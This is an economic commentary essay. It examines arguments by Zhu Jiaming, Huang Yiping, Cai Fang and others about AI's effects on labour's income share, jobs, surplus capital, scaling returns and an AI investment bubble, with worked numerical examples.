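Huang Yiping, the dean of Peking University's National School of Development, fears that the gap will last. In a July talk reported by Cheng Shuwen (2026) in *黄益平：AI重塑收入分配，建议平稳化解职业迭代冲击*, he said that strong supply and weak demand (供强需弱) could become the long-term norm. He compared this to the "Engels' pause" of the first Industrial Revolution, when output per person kept rising but British workers' real wages stood still for decades. Labour's share of income recovered only after 1870, with the help of trade unions and social protection. Huang expects AI to favour capital in a similar way because deploying it takes so much capital. He also disagrees with Zhu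 about policy, arguing that the usual tools smooth out short-term swings but cannot correct an imbalance of this kind.

Zhu responds with the supply-side argument that AI creates its own demand. The token figures so far support this for AI itself. But Huang is worried about total spending, which can fall even when people want more of one product. According to the financial news site Wallstreetcn, Miao Yanliang, chief economist of the investment bank CICC, made this point at a forum in September. He said that Say's law often fails in times of rapid technical change because income moves to owners of capital, who spend less of each additional yuan than workers do.

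An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose that workers spend 90 per cent of their income and owners 50 per cent, and that total output is 100. If workers receive 60 and owners 40, consumption is

0.9 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 74

If labour's share then falls to 40, consumption becomes

0.9 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 66

AI would need to raise output by about 12 per cent, to 74 ÷ 0.66, or about 112, to offset the shift in income and bring consumption back to 74. Workers would still be much worse off, with an income of about 45 instead of 60.

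When labour's share falls in the example, the output that households do not buy grows from 26 to 34, and someone else has to buy it. Firms can do so for as long as they keep building data centres and factories, which is one way equipment production can boom while retail sales stay flat. Exports and government spending can also absorb this output.

### Income and a safety net

Zhu's remedy is for the state to strengthen social protection by raising welfare, narrowing the gap between rich and poor, and guaranteeing a basic minimum for everyone, whether employed or self-employed. His main argument is that people save because they are afraid, and that with this guarantee they would feel confident enough to spend some of their future income now. He also said that handing out money would "of course" increase consumption. When Zhang objected that Chinese households might save it, Zhu replied that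 he was less pessimistic about consumption than many people.

Confidence alone could not offset a shift as large as the one in the example. With labour's share at 40, workers would have to spend 110 per cent of their income to bring consumption back to 74, and they could not borrow indefinitely to do that. However, if output grew by 5 per cent, transferring about 12 in income from owners to workers would close the gap.

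China has room to redistribute income. In a June 2026 talk, Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, put the country's Gini coefficient for disposable income at about 0.465. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has it all. China's figure is close to the average for the mostly rich countries of the OECD before taxes and benefits, which lower that average to below 0.4. Huang suggested taxing some of the exceptional profits of technology platforms and, in the long run, exploring a universal basic income. Zhang Ming also supports a minimum income.

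Paying for it may become harder just when people need it. In an October conversation with Huang, reported by the business news outlet *Yicai*, the former US Treasury secretary Robert Rubin pointed out that governments tax labour much more heavily than capital, so revenue falls when income shifts from labour to capital. The same month, the State Council's general office issued guidance on AI and employment. According to Xinhua, it calls for better social insurance for flexible workers, checks on the employment risks of AI, and a system of income distribution suited to AI. This is broadly what Zhu asked for in September, though its effect will depend on how much funding it receives.

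### Jobs lost and jobs never offered

Zhu is optimistic about employment in the long run. He accepts that AI is replacing more and more human work, but says this has happened repeatedly in history and the friction will ease after a transition. He says AI will transform services and create jobs nobody can foresee, and people working with agents will discover abilities they did not know they had.

Cai thinks this transition may differ from the earlier ones. At the Bund Summit in Shanghai in October 2026, he said that past waves of technology eventually created many new jobs, but AI starts with relatively high-end work, so the people it displaces can only move into lower-end jobs (Sina Finance, *2026外滩年会｜当AI重塑劳动力市场，制度应如何前瞻适配？*, 2026). A programmer who becomes a courier still has a job but produces less, and enough such moves could lower productivity even as AI raises it elsewhere.

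He had set out the underlying problem in June. Productivity is output divided by labour, so a firm can raise it by cutting labour or increasing output. If every firm cuts labour, jobs disappear across the economy, and if every firm produces more with the same staff, there may be too few buyers. Cai expects employment to follow a J shape, falling first and rising later, and wants policy to shorten the fall.

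The fall barely shows in the overall figures so far. Mark Pearson, an OECD official, told the same October panel that a survey of 8,000 employers in 14 countries that summer found that 11 per cent of those using AI had reduced their workforce. Of that group, 9 per cent blamed AI, or about 1 per cent of all the employers using it. But figures on cuts don't include the people whom firms never hire. Cai already saw some companies taking on fewer new programmers, and others neither dismissing nor recruiting while they waited to see what AI could do. He called this a brief quiet period. The new jobs that Zhu considers unforeseeable may well come, but they are not yet open to graduates. At a September forum covered in Ziniu News's *AI新经济开始了？* (2026), the economist Xing Ziqiang warned that entry-level jobs might go first and that new jobs might not arrive as fast as old ones disappear.

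Peng connects the question to the returns that investors expect. If AI fails to replace workers and raise efficiency, the spending on it is a bubble, but few people lose their jobs. If it replaces many workers, the investment pays off but unemployment rises. He sees a possible way out in machines that need people to look after them. If each worker can look after two machines, a firm that goes from two machines to four must hire a second worker. Zhu's picture of managers running teams of people and agents allows for this if the agents need looking after, though an agent that can work alone for 40 hours needs much less supervision.

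## Surplus capital as the source of computing power: Zhu's argument of December 2026

AI agents and their data centres need funding long before either can raise output. Zhu discussed the source of this funding in early December 2026 at a conference for listed companies in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. According to Zhang, he called surplus capital the fundamental driving force of the intelligent economy and said it could not have risen without monetary capital that kept growing. He described AGI itself as a product of ample capital.

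### From cheap money to theorems

Zhu's chain has five links: surplus money, surplus capital, absorption by technology, consumption by firms, and the output of ideas. It starts in 2008, when central banks cut interest rates and adopted quantitative easing, buying bonds with newly created money. Zhu argues that they created too much money, which led to surplus capital.

He does not explain how one became the other, but economists have a standard account. When the Federal Reserve buys a bond from a pension fund, the fund is left with a bank deposit that earns almost nothing. It then looks for a better return from assets such as shares or a stake in a venture capital fund, which invests in young companies. If enough investors do the same, the result is surplus capital in Zhu's sense.

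In the third link, technology companies absorb the surplus. In the fourth, companies consume it as they start up and fail. Zhu thinks bubbles are useful here because they keep the system in balance. Finally, the surplus capital becomes computing power, which produces scientific breakthroughs such as the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The fourth link needs some correction. When a company fails, the staff, landlord and chip supplier it paid still have the money, but its investors lose their claim on future profits. A bubble can therefore destroy a lot of wealth without reducing the amount of money. Zhu would have a stronger argument if he said that bubbles pay for things that cautious investors would refuse to fund, some of which turn out to be useful. Zhu Ning, a finance professor in Shanghai, takes roughly this view. He said at the summer Davos meeting in 2026 that AI could be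 both a bubble and an unprecedented revolution.

Zhu argues that surplus capital, which could also go into houses or gold, needs a large and lasting outlet that raises productivity. He lists seven features that make the intelligent economy suitable. Intelligence becomes a factor of production. The industry needs a great deal of capital and knowledge, so a single company can take in $100 billion. Computing power becomes infrastructure. Returns increase with scale, and progress accelerates. The industry is global but subject to geopolitical rivalry. It is also recursive, since AI now helps to develop AI.

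### Money, prices and output since 2007

Zhu supported the first links with American figures. The yearly rates below are calculated from his multiples, assuming steady growth over eighteen years.

| | 2025 level as a multiple of 2007 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve assets | 7.4 | 11.8% |
| Nasdaq share index | 8.76 | 12.8% |
| M2 | 2.98 | 6.3% |
| Prices | 1.54 | 2.4% |

Money grew much faster than prices, and Zhu has long taken this gap as a sign that technology was absorbing the difference. An identity that economists use for such questions gives a way to check:

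MV = PY

M is the stock of money, P the price level and Y real output. V, the velocity of money, is the number of times a year that the average dollar goes on newly produced goods and services. Real US output in 2025 was about 1.42 times its 2007 level. Velocity must therefore have changed by a factor of

(1.54 × 1.42) ÷ 2.98 = 0.73

The average dollar changed hands about 27 per cent less often. Relative to prices, the money stock had risen to 1.94 times its earlier level (2.98 ÷ 1.54). On a logarithmic scale, where the two causes can be added, real growth accounts for about 53 per cent of that rise and slower circulation for 47 per cent.

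Just over half the gap therefore isn't surplus in any meaningful sense, because an economy that produces 42 per cent more needs more money to buy and sell its output. The rest could be surplus, or money that people left in the bank while interest rates were near zero. Velocity also rose during the AI boom, which counts against Zhu's argument. It had dropped to about 1.1 in the pandemic year of 2020 and was back to around 1.4 by 2025, so there was less idle money for each dollar of spending.

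The sponge is a misleading image in any case, because technology cannot take money out of circulation. If an investor buys a share from another investor, the seller now has the money. If a start-up buys chips, the supplier has it, and the purchase counts as spending in the economy like any other. Cheap money can push up share prices, though, which P does not include.

The Nasdaq rose almost ninefold, but it would only have tripled if share prices had kept pace with M2. In *技术炒作、信贷扩张与科技资产泡沫*, Zhu Min, Yang Siyao and Gong Bing (2024) used a statistical test for periods of explosive price growth and found a large bubble in the Nasdaq since 2020, bigger than the American housing bubble of 2007 but smaller than the internet bubble of 2000. In their model, the causes are abnormal market sentiment, hype about a technology that few firms yet used on a large scale, and credit expansion caused by monetary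 policy. This partly supports the first links in Zhu Jiaming's argument, since loose money is one of the three causes.

### The boom began when money got tighter

Zhu's multiple of 7.4 for the Federal Reserve combines a rise and a later fall in its assets. They grew from about $0.9 trillion at the end of 2007 to almost $9 trillion in the spring of 2022, then fell to about $6.6 trillion by the end of 2025. The Fed was raising interest rates steeply when ChatGPT appeared. By Zhu's own figures, AI's share of the world's venture capital then rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 71 per cent in the first three quarters of 2026. The Nasdaq gained 43 per cent in 2023, when the Fed's main rate reached its peak.

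If capital had been in surplus, it should have been cheap. Yet the yield on ten-year US government bonds, after allowing for expected inflation, rose from about −1 per cent in 2021 to around 2 per cent in 2023 and stayed near that level. Capital became more expensive, as one would expect if a promising new technology had increased the demand for it.

Another of Zhu's figures weakens his argument. He noted that US investment in information technology reached 4.55 per cent of GDP in 2025, above the 4.40 per cent of the internet boom in 2000. But in 2000 the Fed had not yet used quantitative easing, and its main rate peaked at 6.5 per cent. Investors put almost the same share of GDP into technology without the surplus money that Zhu considers indispensable.

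Zhu has a good answer to the point about timing, which is that the stock of money matters more than its latest change. The Fed withdrew only part of the money it had created, and M2 at the end of 2025 was still about 45 per cent higher than at the end of 2019. Investors who had grown rich on property, shares and cryptocurrency still had that wealth when AI emerged as a new investment. Money has also become easier again. The *China Economic Times* wrote in August 2026 that global liquidity was loosening while American technology shares remained highly valued.

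Government borrowing helps his case further. The investor Ruchir Sharma, in an October 2026 article for *Foreign Affairs*, points out that the US deficit exceeds 6 per cent of GDP and that interest rates are far below what historical rules of thumb would require. He uses an accounting identity associated with the economists Michał Kalecki and Jerome Levy:

profits = investment + government deficit + trade surplus + spending out of profits − workers' saving

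When a government spends more than it collects in taxes, the difference becomes somebody's income, and much of it reaches companies. Sharma calculates that the deficit supports more than half of American corporate profits. We can't use the formula to work out how far profits would fall if the government borrowed less, because it is an identity and its other terms would change too. But it does show why the profits that pay for data centres depend partly on easy policy. Investment is also on the right-hand side, so what one company spends on a data centre adds to the profits of others.

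This is probably the best defence of Zhu, though it narrows his claim. Easy money and deficits let the boom grow larger and last longer, but they do not explain why it started in late 2022 or why it was about AI. In 2021, when money was far easier, investors were buying NFTs.

### Who pays for the computing power

Large technology companies pay for much of the investment in computing power themselves. In 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft invested about $410 billion, which they could cover from the well over $500 billion in cash that their operations brought in. They can do the same with the $725 billion planned for 2026 only if that cash has grown quickly, and Sharma finds that the net debt of the big cloud companies is rising. He adds that leases and other obligations outside their balance sheets will bring roughly $3 trillion more in debt over the next ten years.

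Some of their income is also less reliable than it looks. A technology giant may invest in an AI company that uses the money to buy the giant's cloud services, so the investment returns as revenue. Zhu could fairly call this a use of surplus capital, but reinvesting profits from search, advertising and online shopping is very different from a central bank creating money that has nowhere to be invested.

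Zhu also said that most new capital had gone to AI, but his figure of 71 per cent covers only venture capital, a small market that raised about $1.7 trillion worldwide from 2023 to the third quarter of 2026, or around $450 billion a year. The world spends roughly $30 trillion a year on fixed investment, which includes houses, roads, factories, machines and other lasting equipment, and Zhu puts AI's share of that at about 2 per cent.

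He could reply that "new" capital means the yearly increase in investment. Suppose world fixed investment grows by 5 per cent, or $1.5 trillion, in a year. The four companies' extra $315 billion in 2026 would then be about a fifth of that growth, a large share for four companies but not most of it.

The last step, from money to computing power, takes time. Li Jia and Zhang Dandan (2026), in *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？*, argue that capital has become scarce again, because even a company that has raised enough money must wait for chips, buildings and electricity. If factories can make only ten units of chips this year, raising the budget from 100 to 200 doubles the price and buys no additional computing power. The extra money goes to the chipmakers, who may use it to build another factory. Zhu accepts much of this, since computing power and energy were on his own list of scarce things. He means a surplus of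 money alongside a shortage of physical capital, but the term "surplus capital" does not distinguish the two.

### Increasing returns to scale

Zhu said that the scaling law turns the technical road map into a basis for allocating capital and makes the investment compulsory. He also claimed increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles output. In his 2023 essay, he had remarked that scaling meets limits.

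The scaling law itself describes diminishing returns. Suppose that a model's prediction error E depends on computing power C as

E = a × C^(−0.05)

where a is a constant. The exponent is close to what OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020. Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the error falls by about 11 per cent. Halving it would take about a million times the computing power.

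A small technical improvement can still be worth a lot to customers, especially on the long tasks that agents now take on. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake in 37 per cent of attempts. At 99.5 per cent, it will do so in 61 per cent.

Increasing returns come more reliably from the cost side. A developer trains a model once and can then serve any number of users with it. If training costs $1 billion and serving each user costs $50 a year, the first-year cost per user is $150 with 10 million users and $60 with 100 million. The cost per user can't fall below $50, and that minimum rises when people switch from chats to agents.

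The two effects work in opposite directions. If the next model needs ten times the training budget, $10 billion, the cost per user with 100 million users goes back up to $150. The developer then has ten times the customers and an error 11 per cent lower, at the same cost per user. This works as long as the number of users, or what they will pay, keeps up with the training bill. The investment can fairly be called "compulsory" for a company whose rivals are all making it, whether or not it pays off.

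Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, argues that the scaling strategy must fail and the data-centre bubble will burst. His technical argument is much less convincing now, given the tasks and proofs that models can complete, but his financial argument remains stronger. He puts planned investment in data centres at $5 trillion for 2026 to 2030. If the equipment lasted ten years on average, depreciation alone would eventually reach $500 billion a year, and if it lasted five years, $1 trillion. Anthropic's recurring revenue of just over $60 billion a year is small compared with either figure.

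### Advice for investors

Zhu told his audience that the age of investing without AI was over, and that ideas formed when capital was scarce needed to change. He wants investors to commit for the long term and accept that returns depend on companies reaching technical goals. He also wants them to share in the gains of the whole industry through index funds and holdings along the supply chain, and to judge companies first by their position at the scientific frontier.

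He added six principles for investors. They should ask where capital is going before asking what a company is worth, and look for scarcity in new places. They should treat failure as normal and count on a few successes to pay for the failures. They should also reconsider the cost of holding cash while money keeps expanding, distinguish share bubbles from debt bubbles, and combine knowledge of economics, technology and investment.

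Spreading money widely makes sense in an industry where Sharma expects a drastic shake-out among some 70,000 AI start-ups. But if nine of ten equal investments fail completely, the tenth must grow tenfold just to return the original money, and it is harder to find such a company when everyone is paying high prices.

The first principle is riskier, because an investor who values companies by the supply of capital depends on others continuing to supply it. The warning about cash is also overstated. By Zhu's figures, cash lost about 2.4 per cent of its buying power a year before interest, whereas the Nasdaq fell by a third in 2022 alone.

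The distinction between share bubbles and debt bubbles is the most valuable of the six. A collapse in share prices makes shareholders poorer, but when borrowers default, lenders may fail too and harm companies that had nothing to do with the bubble. Zhu's relaxed view of bubbles suits share bubbles, and Sharma's figures suggest that the AI boom is becoming more like a debt bubble. Sharma thinks a rise in long-term interest rates could end the boom.

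Zhu's December argument also contrasts oddly with his July 2026 essay on the disappearance of money. There he argues that AI weakens money by taking over its functions, which include carrying information about what is scarce and giving its holder a claim on other people's labour. This raises the question of what long-term investors would be repaid in. The essay suggests an answer, since Zhu concludes from failed attempts to abolish money in Soviet Russia and Maoist China that money survives as long as scarcity does. By that test, the shortages he listed in December should keep money in use for some time.

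### A bubble, mass unemployment, or useful machines

Investors get their money back only if AI makes the economy more productive, which brings back Peng's dilemma between a bubble and unemployment. Besides having people look after machines, Peng suggests other ways out. In an ageing society, if employers automate because they cannot find workers, the investment earns a return and nobody loses a job. AI could also raise output without replacing anyone by speeding up innovation. Zhu's chain ends in this kind of research result, but the investors who paid for the computing power may earn nothing from a theorem.

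Estimates of AI's effect on growth are consistent with either outcome. Peng cites two Nobel laureates, Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to growth over ten years, and Philippe Aghion, who estimates 0.68, or 0.8 to 1.3 when the estimate is based on the effects of electricity and earlier information technology. Some technologists expect world output to grow by more than 20 per cent a year. In an economy the size of America's, Acemoglu's figure would mean about $220 billion of extra output a year after a decade, less than a third of what four companies plan to invest in 2026. Aghion's 0.68 would mean more than $2 trillion, enough to reward investors well if they received a reasonable part of it. Acemoglu's estimate is probably too low, because he made it before AI agents could work for days at a time.

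So far, companies at the top of the supply chain are making most of the money. At a September forum in Shanghai, Li Zhenhua of the Ant Group's research institute said that returns were fairly clear for computing power, but that models and applications were still under pressure to make money. This cannot go on indefinitely, because chip sellers' revenue comes from what model developers spend.

Liu Yuanchun, the president of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, proposed a different test at the same event. He asks whether the computing power and data centres built during a bubble become real productive capacity, and is not alarmed by the bubble itself. After the internet bubble burst, the physical capital it left behind supported later growth. By this standard, Zhu could be right that bubbles are useful even if most of today's investors lose money.

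The comparison with the internet is less comforting because optical fibre laid in 2000 can still carry data, while an AI chip may be obsolete in five years. Suppose $60 of every $100 goes on chips that last five years, and $40 on buildings and power connections that last twenty. After five years, buildings and connections worth about $30 would be left. The models and the knowledge of how to build them would also survive, and may be worth more than the buildings. But Sharma thinks productivity gains could take decades to appear, and if he is right, somebody will have to buy several more generations of chips before they do.
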